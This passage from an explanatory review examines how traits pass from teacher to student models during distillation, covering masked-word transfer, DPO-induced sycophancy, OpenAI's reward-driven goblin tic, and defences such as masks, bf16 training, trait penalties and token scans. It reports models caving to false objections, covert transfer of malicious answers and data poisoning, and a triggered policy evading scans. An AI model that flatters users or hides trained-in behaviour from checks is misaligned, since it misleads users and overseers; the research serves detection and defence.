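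Yes-or-no verdicts do not separate sycophancy well from a general habit of agreeing, because agreement with true claims has little room to rise. In the invented example, the student that says yes more readily to everything has a transfer of zero. But if "yes" and "no" were the only possible replies, its rate of agreement would rise from 1% to 73% on false claims and stay above 99% on true ones, so it would look sycophantic by rates alone. The judge's verdicts show that the behaviour appears in ordinary replies, but showing that it is more than a habit of saying yes requires the log-probabilities and the prompts without claims.

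### Contrarian teachers and other models

Madl repeated the experiment with contrarian teachers, which disagree with the user whether or not the claim is true, and tested both behaviours in the Gemma and Qwen families. The masked students acquired 0.49 to 0.69 of the teacher's effect. Training only the body gave 0.55 to 0.73, and training only the unembedding matrix to the same loss gave 0.04 to 0.21. Masking the neighbours did not remove either behaviour.

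The judge's scores could not confirm the contrarian result, because a model that avoids taking a position also agrees less often with true claims, just as a contrarian model does. The placebo students scored 0.86 to 1.03 times the teacher's contrarian effect without having learned to contradict anyone. The evidence for contrarian transfer therefore comes only from the log-probabilities and the test of specific claims.

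In Gemma-3-4B, training the body alone gave a sycophancy score of 0.64, close to the smaller model's. But the masked student gave agreement words a probability of 0.53 on prompts without a claim, compared with 0.06 in Gemma-3-1B. The mask therefore did much less to prevent an automatic "yes" in the larger model, which makes that model's sycophancy score harder to interpret.

A harmless stand-in for a conditionally triggered policy behaved alike: it passed through the mask and depended on the network body.

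### Claims in the training prompts

Madl's training and test prompts both contained factual claims, so the student could learn how the teacher responds to a claim from the unmasked words in the labels. In the owl experiment, by contrast, the training data had nothing to do with animals. Madl describes his result as masked transfer with the relevant condition present, which here means a claim in the prompt. He did not measure whether sycophancy passes through unrelated text. That omission matters less for a developer who distils an assistant on real conversations, because users make claims in many of them.

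The test also used only about 20 held-out facts. The range of 0.60 to 0.67 reflects differences between training seeds, and another set of facts could give a noticeably different figure.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) provides better evidence on data without sycophantic examples. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its training data. When the user objected to a correct answer to a factual question, for example by asking "Are you sure?", the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before its DPO training and 32% of the time after it.

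The preference data offered no obvious explanation. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of those. The model did not give in to a false objection in any of the 11. A language model scored every pair and marked 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user.

The sycophancy seems to come from which models wrote the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test. When Blank, Ying and colleagues trained only on this half, the student's sycophancy rate reached 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, which means much of the effect depends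 on the contrast between the two teachers.

The researchers tried filtering the data with a method that ranks training examples by how closely they match the change in the model's behaviour, but removing as many as 60,000 of them had only a weak effect. Around 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full rise in sycophancy. The signal therefore seems to be spread across the dataset. Madl's test with a thousand masked tokens suggests it is also spread across the vocabulary.

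The two experiments address different gaps. Blank, Ying and colleagues left words of agreement in the data, so they did not test a mask. Because their measure covers only one side, it also can't distinguish a student that became sycophantic from one that became readier to change any answer when challenged. Larger models in their tests were often more sycophantic, so it is hard to separate the teachers' sycophancy from other differences that come with size. No one has yet combined a mask on agreement words, training text without claims, and a test on both true and false claims.

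### The unexplained part of the transfer

Madl explains the preference for a favourite word through the word's neighbours, but he has no comparable explanation for sycophancy. He tested one candidate, the direction in which the teacher's weights moved during its own fine-tuning, in Gemma-3-1B with five seeds each for sycophancy and contrarianism.

The student's weight changes pointed only slightly in the teacher's direction, with a cosine of about 0.04 at the start of training and 0.11 at the end. Removing the component in that direction left 80% to 88% of the transfer intact. Shrinking the whole weight change by an equal amount preserved almost all of the transfer, so the teacher's direction contributes more than its size would suggest. But most of the behaviour depends on other changes in the network body. Madl has not identified these changes, so a developer has no specific part of the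 model to repair.

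## Creature words filtered from OpenAI's training data

Researchers applied all the masks described so far to models they had built for testing. The one documented word filter on a deployed product comes from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins in unrelated answers. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training and describes four remedies, including filtering training data that contained creature words. OpenAI has not published a test of the filter alone, but the episode shows how a word can spread through a production pipeline and how hard it is to decide which words to filter.

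### How the habit grew

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) gives typical examples, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins." OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the rises may amount to few answers overall, as Antena 3's *ChatGPT nu mai are voie să vorbească despre goblini, porumbei sau ratoni*, a Romanian report based on BBC coverage, points out.

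The increase was larger in GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt to their conversations. The "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt included a request for "playful use of language", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations without that prompt.

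OpenAI next looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's answers receive scores and high-scoring answers become more likely. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the score designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with one of those words. OpenAI did not report how much higher the score was or how many datasets it examined.

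The comparison doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the score was meant to reward playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself made a difference. If the score mainly favoured playfulness, deleting the word from the data would leave the rewarded style in place.

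The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet OpenAI found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Raising these words' logits by the same amount under every prompt would have this effect. Adding δ to a word's logit multiplies the word's odds by exp(δ), and if the word is rare, its probability rises by almost the same factor. If δ is 1, a word with a probability of 1 in 100 under one prompt and 1 in 8,000 under another becomes about 2.7 times as likely under both. OpenAI did not publish an analysis of the weights, so this is only a possible explanation.

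How widely a learned word spreads to other prompts can depend on the training prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers containing the word "Goblin", using one of 15 system prompts for each model. The word spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" and much less with some other prompts. After training with a playful prompt, the share of answers mentioning goblins was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under others.

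The two findings are compatible, because Zhao and colleagues measured a difference in percentage points and OpenAI measured a proportional increase. ChatGPT's habit was also concentrated under one prompt, but it grew at a similar pace elsewhere. In another test, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, then continued training it under a different prompt. The gap fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points, probably in large part because the first stage had already taught the habit for all prompts. General training data that contains a tic can also teach it for all prompts.

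### Rewarded answers as training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop between the reward and the data:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
2. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so the word appears more often in rollouts, the answers a model generates during training.
3. Developers use some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in the chosen text.
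4. The fine-tuned model uses the word more readily, which gives the reward more creature answers to favour.

A small calculation shows why the reward and the reuse are more powerful together. Let p be the share of answers that contain "goblin". Suppose the pipeline is s times as likely to keep a goblin answer as another answer to the same prompt. The share among the kept answers is

p′ = s · p / (s · p + 1 − p)

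If s is 1, the share stays the same, so a model that learned perfectly from a fair sample of its predecessor's answers would have the habit to the same degree. If s is 1.5, five rounds raise the share from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 130. These invented numbers illustrate how a modest preference can have a large effect after several rounds.

The third step closely resembles hard-label distillation, with an earlier model or checkpoint as the teacher and a later one as the student. Unlike soft-label distillation, supervised fine-tuning uses only the generated text, so a filter can remove "goblin" from the labels completely. The loop differs from ordinary distillation because the reward influences which answers the student is trained on.

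The habit could also have spread by routes other than fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning under the Nerdy prompt changes weights that the model uses under every prompt, and filtering text does not affect those changes. OpenAI also names preference data as a possible route. A biased judge can pass on a preference by choosing between answers, as Magistrali and colleagues found with number lists. OpenAI did not estimate how much each route contributed.

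OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The model could learn these words directly from its labels, so no hidden signal is needed to explain the spread. The episode is an example of the problem a filter is meant to solve, but it doesn't show that a preference can transfer through masked labels.

### The two errors of a word list

OpenAI first searched for "goblin" and "gremlin". It later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same tic, so a filter for the first two words alone would have missed four others. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and a filter for every animal would have removed them too. OpenAI did not explain how it found the additional words, and it has not published the full list used in the filter.

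Even the longer list would miss some cases. One user quoted by Mother Jones received the phrase "Tragic little digital swamp creature", which contains none of the six words. Another user, who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, reported in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* that "goblins and tiny hats" kept appearing in the conversation. A list of creatures would not include hats, which may come from the same playful style as the goblins.

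"Gremlin", "troll" and "ogre" are plausible neighbour tokens of "goblin", so they may have appeared through the mechanism Madl found in Pythia, or the reward may have favoured each word directly. OpenAI has not released the model's unembedding matrix, so outside researchers cannot check how similar the rows for these words are.

The figures for GPT-5.1 give a rough idea of how many good examples a filter might delete. Use of "goblin" rose by 175%, so if ordinary use stayed constant, about 36% of the new total (100 of every 275 uses) was ordinary. The same calculation gives 66% for "gremlin", so a filter would have deleted about two ordinary uses for each extra one. Engineers do use the word. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* cites "gremlins in the machine" as common shorthand for hidden complexity. The percentages describe ChatGPT's answers just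 after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 probably contained a larger share of unwanted uses.

The matching rule can cause further losses. A search for the letters "troll" also finds "controlled", and "ogre" occurs inside "progress". Matching whole words avoids this, but a rule that matches only the singular will miss "goblins". Even perfect matching doesn't separate a troll in a question about Norwegian folklore from one in an answer about a database. Adding words to the list catches more of the tic but also deletes more good text.

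OpenAI's instruction for Codex, its coding tool, addresses both errors in a way that a list cannot. As quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it names the same six creatures and adds "other animals or creatures", which covers the missing relatives. It also exempts any creature that is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question, which requires reading the context. However, the instruction affects only answers given under that prompt and does not change the model's weights.

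### Four remedies and the missing comparison

OpenAI's four remedies affect different parts of the system.

| Remedy | What it changes | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 | The system prompt in some users' conversations | Fewer goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removing the reward that favoured goblins | Later reinforcement learning | None |
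| Filtering data that contained creature words | Later training on text | None |
| Adding an instruction to Codex | GPT-5.5's answers in Codex | None |

OpenAI attributes the drop in GPT-5.4 to retiring the Nerdy personality, and its other figures make that plausible. If answers to Nerdy users had mentioned goblins at the same rate as answers to everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. That would require no change to the model's weights, so the drop is not evidence that the filter worked.

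GPT-5.5 doesn't test the filter either, because OpenAI began training it before finding the cause and so didn't filter its data from the start. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that removing a prompt does not remove a habit that has already spread beyond it.

Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, plotted creature words in its own traffic and confirmed that GPT models had come to use them more. In a statement quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena also said it had not instructed the models to avoid the words.

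The post's own tests found less evidence of the habit. Its author asked each model ten times for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". With no system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. GPT-5.5 also did not mention goblins in ten conversations about fantasy and adventure. The author took these results as evidence against the theory that human feedback in training caused the habit, and added a link to OpenAI's explanation when it appeared.

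Part of the problem was the small sample. If "goblin" appears in a quarter of a model's answers, there is still about a 6% chance that it appears in none of ten. The question was also a problem, because the habit was using goblins as metaphors in answers about other subjects, and asking for a favourite word does not test that. A developer who checked a filtered model this way could wrongly conclude that the filter had removed the habit.

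The Codex instruction would be easier to test than the training-data filter. According to Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the instruction appears in a file that OpenAI published with the tool's open-source code. OpenAI also provided a command that starts Codex without the line about goblins, so anyone with access could compare GPT-5.5's answers with and without it. The filter can't be tested this way because OpenAI has not released two models that differ only in whether it was used.

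Counts of creature words in the output of models that began training after the investigation could show whether the combined remedies worked, but there appear to be no published counts for any model after GPT-5.5. A low count wouldn't show how much the filter contributed, because OpenAI also removed the reward. Measuring the filter's effect would require training two models with the same rewards, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and then counting creature metaphors in their ordinary answers, including creatures that were not on the list.

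## Checks and repairs to add to a mask

A developer who masks a word can also try to predict the transfer before training, limit it during training, or look for it in the finished student. These measures require different kinds of knowledge, and researchers have tested them on different kinds of transfer.

| When | Measure | What the developer needs | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Alignment of the first update with the teacher | The teacher's weights | Masked words |
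| Before | Closeness of the target to its neighbours | The target | Masked words |
| Before | Orthogonalising the target's row | The target | Masked words |
| During | Storing weights at low precision | Nothing about the preference | Masked words |
| During | Rewording prompts or mixing teachers | Nothing about the preference | Number lists |
| During | Trait-direction control | A description of the preference | Number lists |
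| During | Liminal training | The original model | Handwritten digits |
| After | Scanning for raised tokens | Comparison students without the preference | Masked words |
| After | Orthogonalising the token found | The target, which the scan can supply | Masked words |

### Predicting transfer from the first update

Cloud and colleagues' theorem does not establish how far a student's first step takes it towards the teacher. Madl tried to predict transfer from how closely that step points in the direction the teacher moved during fine-tuning. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of the network body and θ_T the teacher's weights after its own fine-tuning. The student's first update points in the direction

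d₀ = −∇L_distill(θ₀)

and its alignment with the teacher, which Madl calls coverage, is the cosine

cos(d₀, θ_T − θ₀) = d₀ · (θ_T − θ₀) / (|d₀| · |θ_T − θ₀|)

A developer can calculate this before training the student, but needs the teacher's weights, which the provider of an outside model may not release.

The method worked very well in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where students learned from a teacher's extra outputs on random noise. Madl had expected one type of noise to transfer little. Its coverage was only 0.056, but a curve fitted to earlier runs predicted an accuracy of 0.815, and the trained student reached 0.825. Across 54 types of noise, coverage separated students that learned the digits from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.997. This is the chance that a randomly chosen student that learned the digits has higher coverage than a randomly chosen one that did not,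 and guessing would give 0.5.

Madl then tested coverage as a predictor of transfer on the fifty words he had sampled for each of two language models. He counted a word as transferring if its masked probability rose above 0.30. He also tested a simpler predictor, the similarity of the target's unembedding row to those of its neighbours.

| Predictor | AUROC in Pythia-1B | AUROC in Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|
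| Alignment of the first update | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Target's closeness to its neighbours | 0.58 | 0.41 |

In Qwen, twenty of the fifty words transferred. A coverage threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless words missed 70% of the words that transferred, so the check would clear 14 words that transfer and 24 harmless ones. About 37% of the cleared words would transfer, compared with 40% of all the words, so a developer would learn almost nothing from a word passing the check.

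The correlation in Pythia does not reflect the cause of the transfer. When Madl gave the student a separately trained base model, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07, but the student acquired at least as much of the preference, so a developer who took low coverage as a sign of safety would have been wrong. Madl does not fully explain why the correlation appears in Pythia but not in Qwen. Pythia has a separate unembedding matrix, but the two models also differ in size, architecture and tokenizer.

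Closeness to neighbours had looked more promising in six pairs of words matched for frequency. In Qwen, the word closer to its neighbours leaked more in every pair, but Madl had chosen the pairs to differ in closeness. A predictor trained on several features of the unembedding matrix scored only 0.65 to 0.79 when he applied it to the other model family.

Coverage better predicted which preference a student would acquire. Madl compared the first update for each of six teachers with the direction in which each of the six had moved. The highest cosine identified the transferred word in all six cases. This could help a developer who already has several suspect teachers to compare, but it does not show whether a new teacher is safe.

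### Editing a known target before training

A developer who knows the target can skip the prediction and orthogonalise the target's row before distillation. In Pythia-410M, this worked as well as editing the trained student, and again it did not raise perplexity or stop the student from learning the word from unmasked labels.

The two-sided mask helps preserve the edit, because training under it leaves the target's row unchanged in a model with a separate unembedding matrix. The neighbours' rows can still move, but in this test they did not move enough to restore the transfer. The dropped-term mask changes the target's row, so its effect on the edit needs a separate test.

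Like a mask, the edit has to cover every spelling of the word. It could also make the model less likely to use the word where it belongs. Unchanged perplexity on neutral text is weak evidence against this, because a rare word contributes little to the average. A developer who edits the row for a brand name should also test the model on questions about that brand.

### Storing the weights in bf16

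The usual 32-bit format stores numbers to about seven significant decimal digits. The 16-bit format bf16 stores only two or three, so it can lose small training updates. Near 0.02, the values that bf16 can represent are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step adds 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02, the result rounds back to 0.02. A hundred such steps leave the weight unchanged in bf16 but raise it to 0.021 in 32-bit storage.

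Masked transfer seems to depend on many updates of this kind. When Madl repeated the same training in bf16, the target's probability fell from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia and from 0.79 to 0.16 in Qwen. Most developers who train in 16-bit formats would not get this benefit, because they use mixed precision, in which the calculations run in 16 bits but the optimiser adds each update to a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Madl compared the common arrangements in further runs.

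| Training arrangement | Target's probability, Pythia | Target's probability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| bf16 calculations, 32-bit master weights | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| bf16 weights, 32-bit optimiser | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| bf16 throughout | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The numerical precision used for testing made no difference. A Pythia student trained in 32-bit gave the target 0.49 whether Madl measured it in 32-bit or bf16, and a student trained in bf16 gave it 0.035 either way. Low-precision training therefore prevents most of the transfer from forming, and a developer can check a finished model at either precision.

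Rounding is an incomplete defence, because 0.035 is still about 500 times the target's starting probability. It can also erase useful updates as easily as unwanted ones. In the sycophancy experiment, the false-claim agreement scores of four clean students differed by 2.3 to 3.7 between 32-bit and bf16 training.

### Rewording prompts and mixing teachers

Schrodi and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that transfer through number lists is fragile. Paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppressed it, even when the biased teacher did the paraphrasing. Mixing lists from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher usually suppressed it too, although both teachers had the same preference. A developer can use either measure without knowing what the preference is.

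Mixing probably works because the signal in a number list is specific to the model that wrote it. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen student on owl lists from three teachers, selecting the lists that the student associated most strongly with owls. The student named owls in 10.4% of its answers when the teacher was also Qwen, 2.1% when it was Gemma and 1.0% when it was Llama. Replacing part of the Qwen data with Gemma data therefore weakens the signal.

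This reasoning does not apply to a masked word. Different models have similar neighbours for "seven", so two teachers that both favour "seven" should raise the same neighbours, and mixing them should help little. Mixing in a teacher without the preference would at least dilute the signal, but no one has measured by how much.

Paraphrasing has also failed in other settings. In work by Gisler and colleagues, student models acquired a preference from the teacher's faithful paraphrases, though there the students trained on the paraphrases themselves. Madl cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which data poisoning survived eleven defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing all of it. Rewording the prompts takes little effort and is worth adding for data like number lists, but it is poor evidence that ordinary prose is safe.

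### Limiting drift towards a named trait

Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss when the student moves too far towards a trait the developer has named. Their method first builds a probe, a fixed set of questions and answers that measures the trait:

1. The developer writes system prompts that express the trait and others that are neutral, along with questions whose possible answers are labelled as showing the trait or not.
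2. The original model gives a log-probability per token for every answer under every system prompt.
3. For each question and prompt, the method subtracts the average for neutral answers from the average for trait answers. It then subtracts the average of these differences over the neutral prompts.
4. A singular value decomposition reduces the resulting table to a few main patterns, enough to retain 95% of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values). The direction from the neutral prompts to the trait prompts within those patterns gives a weight for each answer.

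Every five training steps, the method asks the student the same questions under its normal system prompt. The student's drift is

δ = w · (ℓ_now − ℓ_start)

where w contains the weights from step 4 and ℓ contains the log-probabilities of the answers. The training loss becomes

L = L_CE + λ · [max(0, δ − h)² + max(0, −h − δ)²]

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and λ, which the researchers set to 0.05, controls the strength of the penalty. The allowed drift h is one standard error of the original model's score, estimated from the variation between questions. If h were 0.2, a drift of 0.1 would add nothing to the loss, while a drift of 8 would add about 3.

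The researchers tested the method on students trained with LoRA on number lists. The table shows how often the students named the animal or gave a malicious answer, averaged over three training runs.

| Student and trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% |
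| Qwen, cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen, dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama, owl | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |

The rates under ordinary training are uncertain. For tigers, the standard deviation between runs was 25.9 points around an average of 16.1, and the owl rate was 30.7% in one set of runs but 15.4% in a second. The rates with the penalty were much more stable for most animals. Accuracy on the number task fell by at most 0.14 percentage points in Qwen but by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the Llama animal runs.

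A more general alternative is to penalise any departure from the original model's probabilities, measured by KL divergence. This needs no description of the trait, but it holds back the learning the developer wants. In the malicious-answer test, a KL penalty strong enough to lower the rate to 3.6% reduced task accuracy by 12.3 points. A weaker one lowered the rate to 9.9% and reduced accuracy by 8.8 points, while the trait penalty lowered the rate to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy.

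Liu and colleagues also tried correcting each weight update directly. If the optimiser proposes a change Δ and the drift has gradient q, the next drift should be about δ + q · Δ. When that value falls outside the allowed range, the method replaces it with the nearest permitted value δ* and makes the smallest change to the update that achieves it:

Δ′ = Δ − q · (δ + q · Δ − δ*) / |q|²

In the second set of runs, this lowered the owl rate in Qwen to 0.3%, compared with 2.0% for the penalty. For tigers, the penalty gave the lower rate, 1.1% compared with 3.1%.

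The results depend less on finding the right direction than the method's rationale implies. When the researchers built the owl probe with shuffled animal labels, the student named owls in only 2.6% of answers, close to the 2.0% with the correct probe. Penalising a random direction perpendicular to the correct one had little effect, leaving the rate at 13.0%. It may be enough to keep the student's answers to questions about animals near their original values. That would make a badly designed probe less of a problem, but it also weakens the evidence that one specific trait direction causes the transfer.

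The developer still has to name the trait, so someone who suspects an unknown preference would not know what system prompt to write. One student can have several penalties. When a teacher was both malicious and fond of owls, using two penalties together lowered the malicious rate from 43.1% to zero and the owl rate from 21.3% to 1.7%. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether a student could drift in ways the probe does not measure, especially over longer training.

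No one has combined this penalty with a masked word. In principle they fit together well, because the two-sided mask's loss does not oppose a rise in the target's probability. A probe with the target among its answers would oppose that rise, and would also bring the target back into the loss as a word the student must not come to favour.

### Liminal training

Liminal training, which Yanagisawa and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a KL penalty that starts strong and fades to zero. The penalty keeps the student close to the original model early in training, when it would otherwise acquire the trait fastest, and then lets it learn its task more freely. Yanagisawa and colleagues reported that the method suppressed transfer in small language models.

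In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this penalty in a digit classifier with 100 random seeds. The teacher and student shared starting weights, and the student trained only on three extra outputs that represented no digit. Without the penalty, the student classified 55.3% of digits correctly. With the penalty at full strength for the first of five epochs and fading over the other four, the student still reached 49.0%. Learning slowed at first and sped up as the penalty weakened, so the penalty mainly delayed the transfer.

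The researchers stopped the transfer with a different intervention. At each step they calculated two gradients, one for matching the teacher's extra outputs and one for classifying digits. When the two pointed in similar directions, they removed the shared component from the first:

g′ = g_match − [(g_match · g_digits) / |g_digits|²] · g_digits

Accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance for ten digits, while the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. The removed component was tiny, with an average cosine of only 0.0075 between the gradients. Slight agreement between the gradients, repeated over many steps, was therefore enough to teach the student to recognise digits.

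This intervention requires examples of the trait. Kitkana and Arora calculated the digit gradient from labelled images, but a developer worried about an unknown preference has no equivalent data. Their result shows that testing early in training can make liminal training look more effective than it is. It does not refute the earlier findings in language models, where the trait and the task may compete differently.

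### Scanning the finished student

The best check for a masked word is to scan the trained student. The mask removes the target from the loss, but anyone who runs the finished model can still measure the rise in the target's probability. The scan can cover the whole vocabulary, so the developer doesn't need to know the word in advance.

Madl measured every token's probability on neutral prompts and looked for the token with the most unusual rise compared with placebo students, which he trained without the preference. This scan separated affected students from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.999 in Pythia and 0.996 in Qwen. The target was among the five most suspicious tokens in all 32 affected students in each family. The scan worked even when the target's probability was only about 0.0003, roughly five times its starting value.

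The comparison with placebo students matters because the vocabulary is so large. If a developer tested 50,000 tokens separately and accepted a 5% error rate for each, about 2,500 would look suspicious by chance. Madl instead recorded the most extreme score in each of 30 placebo students and flagged a new student only if its own exceeded the 95th percentile of those scores. The false-positive rate was 6.7%, slightly above the intended 5%. If that figure comes from the 30 placebos, it represents two false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 22%.

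Identifying the word was harder than detecting that something was wrong. In a larger test with 60 affected students, a score based on each token's neighbours placed the target in the top five for 80% of them. All the misses involved the same word, which ranked between 6th and 16th. A developer should therefore look beyond the top five before deciding that none of the flagged words matters.

### Repairing a flagged token

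Once the scan has identified a word, the developer can orthogonalise its row in the trained student. Madl's open-source tool, distill-lint, combines the two steps and needs only the student and the base model it came from:

1. It compares the two models and lists the tokens whose probabilities have risen unusually.
2. It orthogonalises each suspicious token's row and checks whether the rise disappears. If it does, overlap with the neighbours was responsible.
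3. It keeps the successful edits and tests the edited model for damage.

The tool can estimate how often it raises false alarms if the developer also supplies placebo students. Madl describes the result from just one student and its base as triage, meaning that it shows the developer where to look.

A raised token is not always a fault. Madl compared OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a released assistant, with its base model. The tokens that rose most included "always", "often", "usually" and "avoid", which reflect the cautious style that developers openly train into assistants. Orthogonalising these words' rows removed the rise, as it does for a masked preference. The test therefore shows how a word rose, but a person has to decide whether the rise is unwanted.

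The edit does not suit every model. In models that use one matrix for input and output, changing a word's row can also change how the model processes that word as input. In the recurrent model RWKV, even edits along random directions affected the result, so Madl could not use orthogonalisation there to test the cause.

He also tried to repair a Pythia student without identifying the target. He used whitening, which evens out the directions in the unembedding matrix so that rows no longer share a few dominant ones. Partial whitening raised perplexity from about 26 to more than 40,000 before it lowered the target's probability. Full whitening brought that probability to zero but destroyed the model. Orthogonalising a single row, by contrast, leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged.

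### What the checks miss in sycophancy

Most of these measures require the target to be a particular word. Madl's sycophantic students had no such target word, and he could not use the checks that worked for masked words to repair those students.

The first update did not predict which training data would transfer more. Its alignment with the teacher was small and positive, about 0.06, and barely changed across different training data. Training in bf16 did not make the student less sycophantic. Its agreement score on false claims was −1.39 after bf16 training, compared with −2.18 after 32-bit training.

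The scan flagged the sycophantic Gemma-3-1B student as unusual, but when Madl orthogonalised the most suspicious tokens, the difference between the student's agreement with false and true claims did not change. The same scan on the same model correctly ranked a masked favourite word first. The flagged tokens in the sycophantic student were side effects of the training, and removing them could make the model look normal while leaving it sycophantic.

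A clean scan is weak evidence against any behaviour that depends on the prompt, because the scan averages next-token probabilities over neutral prompts. A sycophantic model may respond normally until a user makes a false claim. Madl found a similar limit with a harmless stand-in for a conditionally triggered policy. The policy never appeared on the neutral prompts, and the scan detected only an incidental rise in words of compliance. A developer worried about sycophancy has to test the student directly on true and false claims, and one who doesn't know which behaviour to test for cannot rely on the scan to reveal it.

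Trait-direction control may be more useful here, because it measures answers to chosen questions and does not depend on one word. Liu and colleagues used it to reduce malicious answers, which shows that it can limit a behaviour as well as a preference for an animal. They did not test it on sycophancy, which would need a probe with both true and false claims.
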